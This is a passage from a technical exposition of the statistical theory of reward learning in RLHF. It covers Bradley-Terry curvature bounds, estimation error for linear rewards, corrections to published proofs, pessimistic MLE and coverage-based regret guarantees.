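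Published versions of the slope bound differ, sometimes by a lot. Chen and colleagues replace e^(−L) with 1 in the floor, which simplifies it to the slightly smaller 1/(3 + e^L). They compare this with the older constant 1/(1 + e^L)², which they attribute to 2024 work by Liu and others. The older constant equals β², the product of the lower bounds p ≥ β and 1 − p ≥ β. It is loose because p and 1 − p add up to 1, so they can't both be tiny.

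| L | Exact floor | 1/(3 + e^L) | 1/(1 + e^L)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0174 | 0.00032 |
| 6 | 0.00247 | 0.00246 | 0.0000061 |

At L = 6, the older constant is about 400 times smaller than the newer one. An error bound based on the older constant would grow like e^(2L) instead of e^L, although the model and the data are the same.

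### From excess log loss to reward error

A learner minimizes the log loss, so it is often more useful to convert the loss directly into a reward error without going through the probabilities. If the true preference probability is p, a candidate difference Δ̂ has an expected loss of

ln(1 + e^Δ̂) − pΔ̂.

This is smallest at Δ̂ = Δ. The excess over the minimum is the KL divergence from the true distribution of labels to the predicted one. (The same measure serves in the third stage of RLHF to compare two policies.) At the minimum the slope is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only the curvature term. As Zhang and colleagues show, there is some ξ between Δ and Δ̂ for which

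KL = ½ σ′(ξ)(Δ̂ − Δ)².

Applying the limits on σ′ gives

(Δ̂ − Δ)²/(2κ) ≤ KL ≤ (Δ̂ − Δ)²/8.

An excess loss of 0.001 per label implies a reward error of about 0.09 if the responses are nearly evenly matched. With L = 6, the error could be as large as 0.90.

By the lower bound, the reward error is at most √(2κ × KL), so it can grow like e^(L/2) for a given excess loss. For a given probability error, it can grow like e^L. The rates differ because near-certain probabilities are easier to estimate. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the observed share is 0.016 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0016 for a pair whose true reward difference is 6. Dividing each by the slope of the link gives standard errors for the reward difference of about 0.06 and 0.64. The second is only ten times the first, although the slope is a hundred times smaller, because the standard error of the share is also ten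 times smaller.

When the largest reward difference L is large, Chen and Tan's proof gives a much weaker lower bound on the KL divergence than the direct argument. They start from Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2(p − p̂)² for two labels with probabilities p and p̂. It holds for all probabilities but is very loose near 0 and 1, where the same change in probability produces a much larger divergence. They then convert the probability error into a reward error, which introduces the square of the logistic function's slope. Their bound is 2e^(−2L) times the squared reward error, while the direct argument gives a factor of about ½e^(−L). At L = 6, these factors are 0.000012 and 0.0012.

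That proof also has a small mistake. One step takes the slope of the link to be at least e^(−L), but the minimum is e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L))². The missing factor is close to 1/4 when all rewards are near zero, where the stated lower bound is 2 times the squared error but the true maximum is 1/8 times the squared error. At L = 6 the missing factor is 0.995, so correcting the mistake would not change how the bound behaves for large L.

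Chen and colleagues also use the probability error as an intermediate step in their main proof. The resulting term contains the squared reward error divided by 2(3 + e^L)², whereas direct conversion would divide it by 2κ. Part of the exponential factor in a published bound can therefore come from the proof method rather than the difficulty of the problem.

### Comparing the limits in different papers

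Researchers limit different quantities and can use the same letter for them. A limit on each reward has to be converted into a limit on the difference between two rewards. The largest difference is R if rewards lie between 0 and R, but 2R if they lie between −R and R.

| Source | Assumption in the source's letters | Largest reward difference | Resulting expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rewards between 0 and R | R | 3 + e^R |
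| Wei and colleagues | Rewards between −R and R | 2R | 2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewards between −B and B | 2B | κ ≈ e^(2B) |
| Chen and Tan | Rewards between −L and L | 2L | Clipping at 1/(1 + e^(2L)) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Feature vectors of length at most L, weight vector of length at most B | 2LB | 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)) |
| Trajectories of H steps | Reward per step between 0 and 1, link scale a | aH | e^(aH) |

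The factors e^R and e^(2R) in the first two rows are equal when the rewards have the same total range. Rewards from 0 to 6 (R = 6) and rewards from −3 to 3 (R = 3) both give e^6.

Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the feature vector to L and the length of the weight vector to B. A reward is the inner product of the two vectors, so its size is at most LB. Two responses can have feature vectors that point in opposite directions, giving one a reward of LB and the other −LB, so the difference can reach 2LB.

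However, the paper's main lemma on estimation error gives the curvature floor as 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where the exponents should apparently be 2LB and −2LB. In the appendix proof, the reward differences range from −2LB to 2LB, and the floor contains e^(2LB). The floor also contains e^(2LB) in the later theorem on rankings split into pairs, which covers the same estimator when each ranking has only two responses. The result for nonlinear rewards likewise uses twice the largest reward. The printed floor would be correct if L limited the length of the difference between two feature vectors. With LB = 3, the printed floor is 0.045 and the corrected one is 0.0025. The main term of the error bound is inversely proportional to the floor, so the correction makes that term about 18 times larger.

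For full rankings, the paper uses a still smaller constant, e^(−4LB), or e^(−2L) if L instead denotes the largest reward difference. This is smaller than necessary for two responses, where the lower bound is about e^(−L). With three or more, one response may take almost all the probability of being chosen first. The first choice then gives very little information about how the others compare, and its contribution to the curvature for two of them can be of order e^(−2L), but later choices in the ranking still compare those responses with each other.

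Separate limits on the two vectors can also overstate the largest difference. In the toy reward model for the answers about the South African president, the weights are 1.6 and −0.2, and the longer feature vector is (1, 2). Their lengths are about 1.61 and 2.24, so the limit 2LB is 7.2, but the actual difference between the two answers is 1.4. The corresponding values of inverse curvature are about 1,355 and 6.3. Chen and Tan point out that their assumption is weaker, because limits on both vectors imply a limit on the rewards but not the reverse. Even a limit on individual rewards can overstate the largest difference if the baseline is far from zero. In the earlier example of rewards between 100 and 101, L is 1, but a limit of 101 on the size of each reward would allow differences of 202.

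For trajectories, the limit L grows with the number of steps. If each of H steps has a reward between 0 and 1, two totals can differ by up to H, so a link scale of a gives L = aH. Suppose a thermostat receives a reward between 0 and 1 every hour, and people compare whole days. With a = 1, L is 24 and κ is about 26 billion. As with single responses, shrinking a to reduce L means assuming weaker preferences. With a = 1/24, L is 1, but people would prefer a perfect day to the worst possible one only 73% of the time.

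## Estimation error when the reward is linear

The simplest case of a linear reward has one pair of responses and one unknown, the reward difference Δ. We can calculate the error in estimating Δ almost exactly, then use the result to judge the bounds proved for rewards with many weights.

### One pair labelled n times

Suppose n people compare the same two responses and a share f of them prefer the first. The maximum likelihood estimate is the observed log-odds:

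Δ̂ = ln(f/(1 − f)).

If p is the true probability, the slope of the average log loss at the true Δ is p − f. It is rarely zero, because f varies from sample to sample with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the slope by the curvature, which is p(1 − p), gives the approximate distance to the minimum:

Δ̂ − Δ ≈ (f − p)/(p(1 − p)).

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of the standard error given earlier, is then about

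[p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)]² = 1/(n p(1 − p)).

One factor of p(1 − p) cancels because the variance of a single label equals the curvature of its loss. This shared value is the label's Fisher information. Fisher information adds across independent labels, and no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the inverse of the total. Switching to another unbiased estimator would therefore not reduce the number of labels needed.

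The same variance equals 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)), which is one over the expected number of wins plus one over the expected number of losses. When p is close to 1, losses are rare and the second term makes up almost all of the variance.

| True Δ | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected labels for the weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 950 | 114 |
| 4 | 5,700 | 102 |
| 6 | 40,500 | 100 |

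About 100 contrary labels are enough to estimate the odds to within 10%, which is an error of about 0.1 in the log-odds. At Δ = 6, collecting that many takes 40,500 comparisons.

The approximation is inaccurate for small samples. If Δ = 6 and 100 people label the pair, they all agree with probability 0.78, in which case the unconstrained estimate is infinite. With probability 0.19 there is exactly one contrary label, and the estimate is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Two contrary labels give an estimate of 3.9. No possible outcome gives an estimate within 1 of the true value. It takes about 1,900 labels to bring the chance of unanimity below 1%.

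### When a finite estimate exists

With more than two responses, the estimate can be finite even when the labels for a pair are unanimous. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, raising any one reward makes some labels more likely and others less likely, and the best fit is finite. L. R. Ford gave the general condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it using a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. Once we fix the baseline, a unique finite estimate exists exactly when we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows.

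If C loses all its comparisons, no arrow leaves C and its estimated reward falls without limit. The estimated difference between A and B can still be finite if each has beaten the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats such cases as logistic regression problems and uses two terms from Albert and Anderson (1984). Complete separation means that some set of rewards predicts every label correctly. Quasi-complete separation means that some set of rewards predicts no label wrongly but leaves some comparisons tied, as when A and B have the same reward and C has a lower one.

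The same test applies to the weights of a linear reward. In the toy model of answers about the South African president, if an answer that names the sitting president always beats one that doesn't, the weight on this feature grows without limit, even if annotators disagree about length.

Ford's condition for a finite estimate depends on which responses win, so choosing comparisons that link all the responses doesn't guarantee that it holds. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points this out and gives a condition that makes a finite estimate likely and can be checked before any labels are collected. This condition depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the labels give about the least certain combination of rewards. An older condition by Simons and Yao (1999), for designs that compare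 every pair, requires many comparisons and a small range of rewards.

The range of reward differences matters because a response with a much higher reward than its alternative often wins every comparison. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) uses the fact that, after k comparisons of a pair, each side has won at least once with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−ck). If reward differences are at most L, each side wins a comparison with probability at least β = 1/(1 + e^L), so we can set c = −ln(1 − β), which is close to e^(−L) for large L. The number of comparisons needed for this guarantee therefore grows like e^L.

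### The bound for many weights

For a linear reward with many weights, the standard result is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. Let xᵢ be the feature vector of the first response in pair i minus that of the second, so the pair's reward difference is the inner product θ·xᵢ. The lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( κ²(d + ln(1/δ))/n + λB² ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

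- θ* is the vector of true weights, and θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate among vectors of length at most B.
- d is the number of weights and n the number of comparisons.
- κ is the inverse of the curvature floor, with the corrected exponent discussed earlier. The paper writes γ for the floor itself.
- Σ is the data covariance, the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over the dataset.
- λ is any positive number, and I is the identity matrix.
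- C is a universal constant whose value the paper doesn't give.

The norm on the left measures errors in rewards instead of errors in individual weights. For any vector v,

‖v‖²_Σ = vᵀΣv = average of (v·xᵢ)².

If v is the error in the weights, v·xᵢ is the error in the estimated reward difference for pair i. With λ = 0, the left side is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has two pairs with feature differences (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the two weights are off by 0.2 and −0.1. The errors in the reward differences are 0.1 and −0.3, and the norm is 0.22.

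This norm doesn't measure errors that affect none of the labelled pairs, such as a wrong weight on length when the two responses in every pair are equally long. Adding λI includes these errors by adding λ times the squared length of v to the squared norm. The right side needs the term λB² because the labels can't reduce these errors. Both weight vectors have length at most B, so the added amount is at most 4λB².

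The lemma also holds with λ = 0 if Σ is invertible, that is, if any change in the weights would alter the reward difference of at least one labelled pair. When Σ isn't invertible, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that the two terms under the square root are equal. The bound then shrinks like 1/√n, but only because λ shrinks too, so errors that can't be detected from the labels count less and less in the norm.

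### The proof

The proof adapts one for items with separate scores in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016). With λ = 0 and v = θ̂ − θ*, the adapted proof has three steps.

1. **Curvature.** Let ℓ(θ) be the average log loss. Its second derivative in the direction v is the average of σ′(θ·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ)². Every σ′ is at least 1/κ, so this average is at least ‖v‖²_Σ/κ. If g is the gradient of ℓ at the true weights, Taylor's formula gives

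   ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + g·v + ‖v‖²_Σ/(2κ).

2. **Gradient at the true weights.** This gradient is the average of (pᵢ − zᵢ)xᵢ, where pᵢ is the true probability for pair i and zᵢ is its label. Each pᵢ − zᵢ has mean zero and absolute value below 1. It follows that gᵀΣ⁻¹g, the squared size of the gradient in the matching norm, has an expected value of at most d/n. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then limits it to a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

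3. **Combination.** The estimate minimizes the loss, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*). Together with the first step and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives

   ‖v‖²_Σ/(2κ) ≤ −g·v ≤ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · ‖v‖_Σ.

   Dividing by ‖v‖_Σ and inserting the limit on the gradient gives the lemma.

The paper leaves out the ½ from Taylor's formula, but the unspecified constant C absorbs the difference. The third step also requires the true weights to be among the permitted ones, because otherwise θ̂ could have a higher loss than θ*.

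### Comparing the bound with the Fisher information

The lemma guarantees a given error with a sample size proportional to κ², while the Fisher information for a single pair gives a sample size proportional to κ. The table shows how many times more labels each calculation requires when the true difference is L than at L = 0.

| L | Fisher information | Lemma 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
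| 4 | 14 | 200 |
| 6 | 101 | 10,300 |
| 8 | 746 | 556,000 |

The extra factor comes from the second step of the proof, which uses the same noise limit for every label. The noise actually shrinks along with the curvature, because near-certain probabilities are easier to estimate. With 40,500 labels on a pair with Δ = 6, the observed share of wins typically differs from the true probability by 0.00025. The constant limit gives a difference of order 1/√n, or 0.005, which is 20 times larger. Since the error falls as 1/√n, making up for this takes about 400 times as many labels. At Δ = 0, the limit is only twice the typical difference, so 4 times as many labels are needed.

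With many weights, the large-sample error also grows linearly with κ. Here the Fisher information is a matrix, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ. A later theorem by Zhu and colleagues shows that, as n grows, the error in the weights becomes normally distributed with covariance 1/n times the inverse of this matrix. The matrix is at least Σ/κ, so the expected squared error in the data norm is at most about κd/n.

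One feature's weight can be poorly estimated even when the average curvature is far above the floor, as it is in the earlier dataset where 90% of pairs have Δ = 1 and 10% have Δ = 6. Suppose that dataset has 100,000 labels, and that the pairs with Δ = 1 differ only in one feature and the pairs with Δ = 6 only in another. The standard error is then 0.0075 for the first feature's weight and 0.20 for the second's, because the 90,000 labels on the first feature don't help estimate the second weight.

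To remove the extra factor, a proof has to match each pair's noise with its own curvature. Replacing the constant in the current proof with the true variance would not be enough. In a mixed dataset, evenly matched pairs have noisy labels and one-sided pairs have little curvature, so the proof would still combine the worst noise with the worst curvature. A sharper proof also has to show that the curvature stays similar between θ* and θ̂, which is only plausible once there are enough labels to bring the two close together. The existing lemma holds for every sample size because its lower bound on curvature applies however far apart they are.

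### Separate scores and the choice of comparisons

Shah and colleagues study d items whose scores lie between −B and B, with a separate score for each item instead of shared features. Their link can be logistic, probit or another function F with suitable curvature. With a link scale of 1, the largest difference is L = 2B. Their bounds use two constants:

- γ is the smallest second derivative of −ln F over the permitted differences.
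- ζ is the largest slope of F divided by F(L)(1 − F(L)).

They measure the error in the same norm as Zhu and colleagues, over the pairs in the dataset. Up to numerical constants, the expected squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate is at most (ζ²/γ²)(d/n). If n is large enough, no estimator can guarantee an expected squared error below (1/ζ)(d/n) for every set of scores. They call the bounds sharp because both are proportional to d/n, but they treat γ and ζ as fixed, so the bounds aren't sharp in L.

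For the logistic link, γ = 1/κ and ζ = κ/4, so the upper bound grows like κ⁴ and the lower bound shrinks like 1/κ. Raising L from 0 to 6 multiplies the sample size in the upper bound by about 106 million, compared with about 10,300 in Zhu and colleagues' bound. The difference comes from the noise term. For a general link, the noise can be as large as the slope divided by F or by 1 − F, and Shah and colleagues bound it by ζ. For the logistic link, the slope equals F(1 − F), so the noise never exceeds 1 and the factor ζ² is unnecessary.

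The paper's printed formulas are not fully consistent. For B = 1 and the logistic link, it gives γ = 0.25 and ζ = 1.43, but its definitions imply 0.105 and 2.38. The value 0.25 is the maximum curvature, which occurs at Δ = 0. The 2015 version has ζ/γ in its bound on the expected error, although the high-probability bound in the same theorem already has ζ²/γ².

The lower bound can't describe the true effect of L. A wider range of scores includes every case in the narrower range, so the worst-case error can't fall as L rises. The proof of the lower bound uses sets of scores that become nearly equal as n grows, and labels are most informative when scores are nearly equal. The proof therefore doesn't show that the error grows exponentially with L.

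The paper proves that the worst-case error is infinite if there is no limit on the scores. For any scores that aren't all equal, there is a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ that the better item wins every comparison. The same labels could occur if all the scores were a thousand times larger, so no estimator can keep the error bounded. The proof doesn't establish how fast the error grows with the limit.

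A small error over the compared pairs doesn't guarantee accurate scores for every item. That also depends on which items people compare. Take ten evenly matched responses and 900 labels:

| Comparisons | Labels per pair | Largest standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of neighbours | 100 | 0.60 |
| One central response with each of the others | 100 | 0.28 |
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.20 |

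In the chain, nine separate errors add up between the two ends, whereas with a central response, no two responses are more than two comparisons apart. Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error over all scores grows like d²/n for the central design and for the design that compares all pairs. It grows at least like d³/n for a chain, or when a single pair connects two large groups.

When differences in reward are large, a chain of comparisons can require fewer comparisons than a direct one. Suppose A and D differ by 6, and B and C lie between them at steps of 2. Estimating the difference between A and D with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,500 direct comparisons, but only about 8,600 in total if annotators compare A with B, B with C and C with D. This saving depends on the log-odds adding up exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The rates in d and n don't reflect it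 because they treat the effect of L as a constant.

The same issue affects the paper's comparison between pairwise labels and numerical ratings. Shah and colleagues find that the error depends on n and d in the same way for both, so the choice between them depends only on the constants. But the error of a rating with normal noise, unlike that of a comparison, doesn't depend on how far apart the responses are in reward. If people could report the difference in reward directly, with normal noise of the same standard deviation as the logistic noise (1.81), 100 reports would be as informative as about 120 comparisons at Δ = 0 and about 12,300 at Δ = 6.

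In practice, ratings may be noisier. The paper reports seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers each, in which some workers compared items and others gave numbers. When the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons, the rate of errors or disagreements was higher than for direct comparisons in six of the seven tasks. For judging the pitch of telephone tones, the rate was 29% for the converted numbers and 20% for direct comparisons. Numerical answers also took longer in every task.

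### A bound with explicit constants

Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues revisit the lemma in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance, α, is positive. For a linear reward and λ = 0, their bound is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ κ √( (d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ))/n ).

The sample size therefore still grows with κ². For λ > 0, the right side is larger by a factor of (λ + α)/α, which grows without bound as α approaches zero.

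Guoxi Chen and colleagues call their bound tighter because, for a fixed λ > 0, the term λB² in the older bound doesn't vanish as n grows. The gain is small for linear rewards. If α is positive, Σ is invertible, and Zhu and colleagues already allow λ = 0, which removes the term. If α is zero, only the older bound holds. The main improvement in the linear case is that the new bound has no unspecified constant.

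Like the older proof, this proof omits the ½ from Taylor's formula. The omission could matter more here because the constant is explicit, but the linear bound is still correct. The loss is convex, and at its constrained minimum it can't decrease in the direction of θ*. Using this condition instead of comparing the two losses gives the same inequality without the ½.

With explicit constants, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence for one pair with L = 6 after about 50 million labels. The normal approximation based on the Fisher information gives about 39,000 labels at Δ = 6. The estimate and the true difference both lie between −6 and 6, so the error can never exceed 12, and the bound falls below 12 only after about 14,000 labels.

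For the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B, reaching a root-mean-square error of 0.2 would take about 10 million labels at L = 2 and 18 billion at L = 6. The large-sample formula κd/n gives about 1 million and 42 million. Even these smaller figures are far above the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Worst-case calculations like these don't explain why reward models work with so little data. Part of the reason may be that most pairs are less one-sided than the limit allows. Another part, Zhu and colleagues suggest, is that the features of meaningful text usually vary in far fewer than d directions.

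The new bound improves more on the older one for nonlinear rewards. Zhu and colleagues' nonlinear bound contains a term that remains even with unlimited data, part of which is proportional to κ. Guoxi Chen and colleagues remove this term by assuming that the second derivatives of the reward change smoothly with its parameters, but their theorem requires B to be below a threshold. With λ = 0 and unlimited data, the threshold is the curvature floor divided by a quantity that increases with the number of parameters. The theorem therefore covers only a small region of parameters when the model is large or L is high. Σ also can't be invertible with fewer comparisons than parameters, which excludes fine-tuning billions of parameters on a typical preference dataset.

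The theory also suggests which comparisons to collect. Guoxi Chen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward model of 84 parameters. After training on 100 labelled pairs, the model predicted 73% of 10,000 preferences correctly. Another 50 trajectories chosen at random raised this to 77%, whereas 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue of Σ raised it to 96%. They don't report the spread of these figures.

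The experiment used a single reward function, so it doesn't test how the error depends on L. Simulations by Shah and colleagues varied the number of items, the sample size and the choice of pairs, and the error fell in proportion to 1/n, as predicted. But the simulations fixed both the limit on the scores and the noise at 1, so they don't test the dependence on L either.

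## From reward error to policy error in offline learning

Lemma 3.1 limits the average error over the labelled pairs, but a policy trained on the estimated reward chooses the response with the highest estimate, and that estimate may depend on very few labels. The usual measure of the resulting harm is regret, the average true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. Most of the theory leaves out the KL penalty and lets the policy choose any response.

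### An accurate reward with a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues show the problem with one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

D is the best response. Of the n labels, n − 1 compare A with B, and one compares B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the labels determine that feature's weight well. The weight on the first feature depends only on the comparison of B with C.

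B is worse than C by 1, so it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If B wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is the largest value that the assumed limit on the weights allows, which is about 1.36 for large n. The estimated reward of A is then about 1.46. A greedy policy, which always takes the response with the highest estimated reward, picks A, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than D's.

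Further comparisons of A with B don't reduce the expected regret, which stays near 0.27 however large n becomes. Theorem 3.9 shows that the regret is at least 0.1 for any n above 1. This bound is lower than 0.27 because the proof conservatively multiplies 0.26 by another probability of 0.5.

The estimated reward is accurate by the measure in Lemma 3.1. With 10,000 labels, the first weight is wrong by 2.36, but this affects only one pair in 10,000, and the root-mean-square error over the dataset is about 0.03. The weight is wrong because the data contain almost no information about the first feature, not because of saturation, since no two responses differ by more than 1.1. The greedy policy favours whichever responses this error makes look good. Zhu and colleagues connect this to overoptimization in practice, where the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a reward model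 continues.

### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

Their remedy, pessimistic MLE, starts from a confidence set containing every weight vector within a distance f of the estimate, measured in the data norm. Lemma 3.1 supplies a value of f for which the set contains the true weights with high probability. The algorithm scores each policy by its lowest average reward over this set and picks the policy with the highest score. For a single response with feature vector φ, the score is

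θ̂·(φ − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ − v)‖.

Here v is a reference feature vector, and the norm is a coverage factor, which is large when few labelled pairs differ in the direction φ − v. The table applies the formula to the four responses in the case where B won its comparison with C. It uses 10,000 labels, C as the reference, λ close to zero and an illustrative f of 0.05.

| Response | Estimated reward | Coverage factor | Pessimistic score |
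|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | 100 | −3.54 |
| B | 1.36 | 100 | −3.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |

The algorithm picks D, although no annotator saw it. In the linear model, D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, so the 9,999 labels on A and B also determine the reward of D. This inference depends on the assumption that the reward is linear in these features.

With f = 0.15, the score of D would be −0.05 and the algorithm would pick C, with a regret of 0.1. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the algorithm will pick D once it has enough labels. The penalties on A and B don't shrink, because their coverage factors grow like √n.

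The reference vector is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose a prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, so without a reference vector, the coverage factor of (1, 1) grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With (1, 0) as the reference, it is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

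### Curvature and coverage in the linear guarantee

Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ constant × √(κ²(d + ln(1/δ))/n + λB²) × Λ,

where Λ is the coverage factor of the best policy's average feature vector. To prove it, write V(π) for the true value of a policy and V_low(π) for its pessimistic score, both relative to v. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the learned one, the regret is the sum of three differences:

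- V(π*) − V_low(π*), which is at most 2fΛ.
- V_low(π*) − V_low(π̂), which is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score.
- V_low(π̂) − V(π̂), which is at most zero if the confidence set contains the true weights.

The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, so A and B can be poorly covered in the example without affecting it. The theorem also holds if any other policy replaces the best one on both sides. When the data don't cover the best policy, the algorithm therefore still performs nearly as well as the policies they do cover.

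The regret bound depends on curvature through f, the size of the confidence set, and on coverage through a separate multiplier. If λ can be zero, the bound is proportional to κΛ√(d/n), so the number of labels needed for a given regret is proportional to κ²Λ²d. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed, and raising L from 0 to 6 multiplies it by about 10,300, the same factor as for estimation error.

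A large L also changes what the algorithm does, because f is proportional to κ. In the example, assuming L = 6 when L = 2 would be enough makes f about 43 times too large. The algorithm then needs roughly 1,800 times as many labels before it stops choosing C.

Zhu and colleagues note that the algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They see the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as an approximation to it, since the penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. The approximation is imperfect because the penalty discourages D if the reference policy rarely produces it, even though the labels determine D's reward well.

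By Theorem 3.10, for large enough n, every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage factor at most Λ. The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. The first response is a baseline with reward zero. Most labels compare the baseline with the second response, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of them compare it with the third, which is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second.

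Suppose there are 10 prompts, a million labels and Λ = 10. Each prompt has 100,000 labels, of which 2,000 involve the third response. The standard error of that response's estimated reward is about 0.045, while the difference the learner has to detect is about 0.03. The learner will therefore choose the wrong response on many prompts.

The lower bound has the same dependence on n, d and Λ as the upper bound, so Zhu and colleagues call pessimistic MLE optimal up to constant factors, one of which is κ. The rewards in their construction are close together, as in the lower bound of Shah and colleagues, so the proof shows that poor coverage increases regret but not that low curvature does. The upper bound on regret is about 100 times larger at L = 6 than at L = 0, while the lower bound is unchanged.

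### General reward functions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to reward functions that need not be linear. They assume that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one, and that every function in the class stays between 0 and a known maximum, which equals L.

Their confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the highest. In the example where four of the five people preferred the Ramaphosa answer, the total log loss is 2.50 at the estimate Δ = 1.39. A margin of ζ = 2 therefore admits every Δ with a total loss of up to 4.50, which is the range from −0.56 to 4.44. The set extends further above the estimate than below it because the likelihood falls more slowly in that direction. With 500 people and the same 80% share, the set runs only from about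 1.2 to 1.6.

The algorithm then picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses. The guarantee has four steps.

1. **The set contains the true reward.** For any fixed candidate, the expected ratio of its likelihood to that of the true reward is 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Extending this to the whole class requires ζ to be about ln(N/δ), where N is the number of brackets, or pairs of lower and upper limits, needed to enclose every candidate's preference probabilities to within 1/n.
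2. **Every reward in the set predicts preferences well.** The distance between two preference distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their two probabilities, or 2|p̂ − p|. Averaged over the data distribution, the squared distance from the true preferences is at most a constant times ln(N/δ)/n.
3. **Good predictions imply accurate reward differences.** By the mean value theorem, the mean squared error in the reward difference is at most κ² times this amount, up to a constant.
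4. **Coverage carries the accuracy over to the target policy.** The coverage coefficient C compares two errors for each candidate reward. One is the average amount by which it underestimates the target policy's advantage over the reference, and the other is its root-mean-square error on the data. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second, or zero if no ratio is positive.

Together these steps give

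regret ≤ constant × C κ √(ln(N/δ)/n).

So the regret scales with κ, and the number of labels scales with κ². With d linear weights, ln N is about d times a logarithm, and the result matches Zhu and colleagues' up to logarithmic factors. The power of κ comes from the third step, since converting the log loss directly can give √κ instead.

If the target policy is the reference itself, C and the bound are both zero, whatever the value of κ. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as the reference with high probability. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each labelled pair as the reference. Low curvature can still limit how much the learned policy improves on that distribution.

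Finding the worst reward for every possible policy is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose a practical version that alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase its reward, and the other changes the reward model to reduce the policy's advantage without lowering the likelihood of the labels too much.

### When people compare whole trajectories

Coverage is harder to achieve when each label compares two sequences of actions. Suppose a controller switches a heater on or off in each of two hours, in the same situation both times, and every recorded run has the heater on for exactly one hour. One possible reward gives 1 for each hour on and 0 for each hour off, and another reverses these values. Every recorded run earns 1 under both rewards, so all the labels are coin tosses and can't distinguish the two. The best policy is to keep the heater on for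 both hours under the first reward and off for both hours under the second. For any policy, the regrets under the two rewards add up to 2.

This is the idea behind a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues. The data contain both actions in both hours, so coverage is good step by step, but neither best trajectory ever appears, and unlimited data of this kind wouldn't help. Per-step coverage is the largest ratio, at any step, of how often the target policy takes an action in a situation to how often that action and situation appear together in the data. Here it is only 2 if the two kinds of run are equally common. The link's curvature doesn't cause the failure, because every compared pair has Δ = 0, where the link is steepest.

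Zhan and colleagues therefore also use per-trajectory coverage, C_tr, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data. They prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order √((C_tr − 1)/n) for large n. Their upper bound depends on C_tr and n in nearly the same way, but it also contains κ.

Per-trajectory coverage can be very poor. If the recorded controller makes the right choice with probability 1/2 in each of 24 independent hours, the per-step coverage coefficient is 2, but the per-trajectory coefficient C_tr is 2²⁴, about 17 million.

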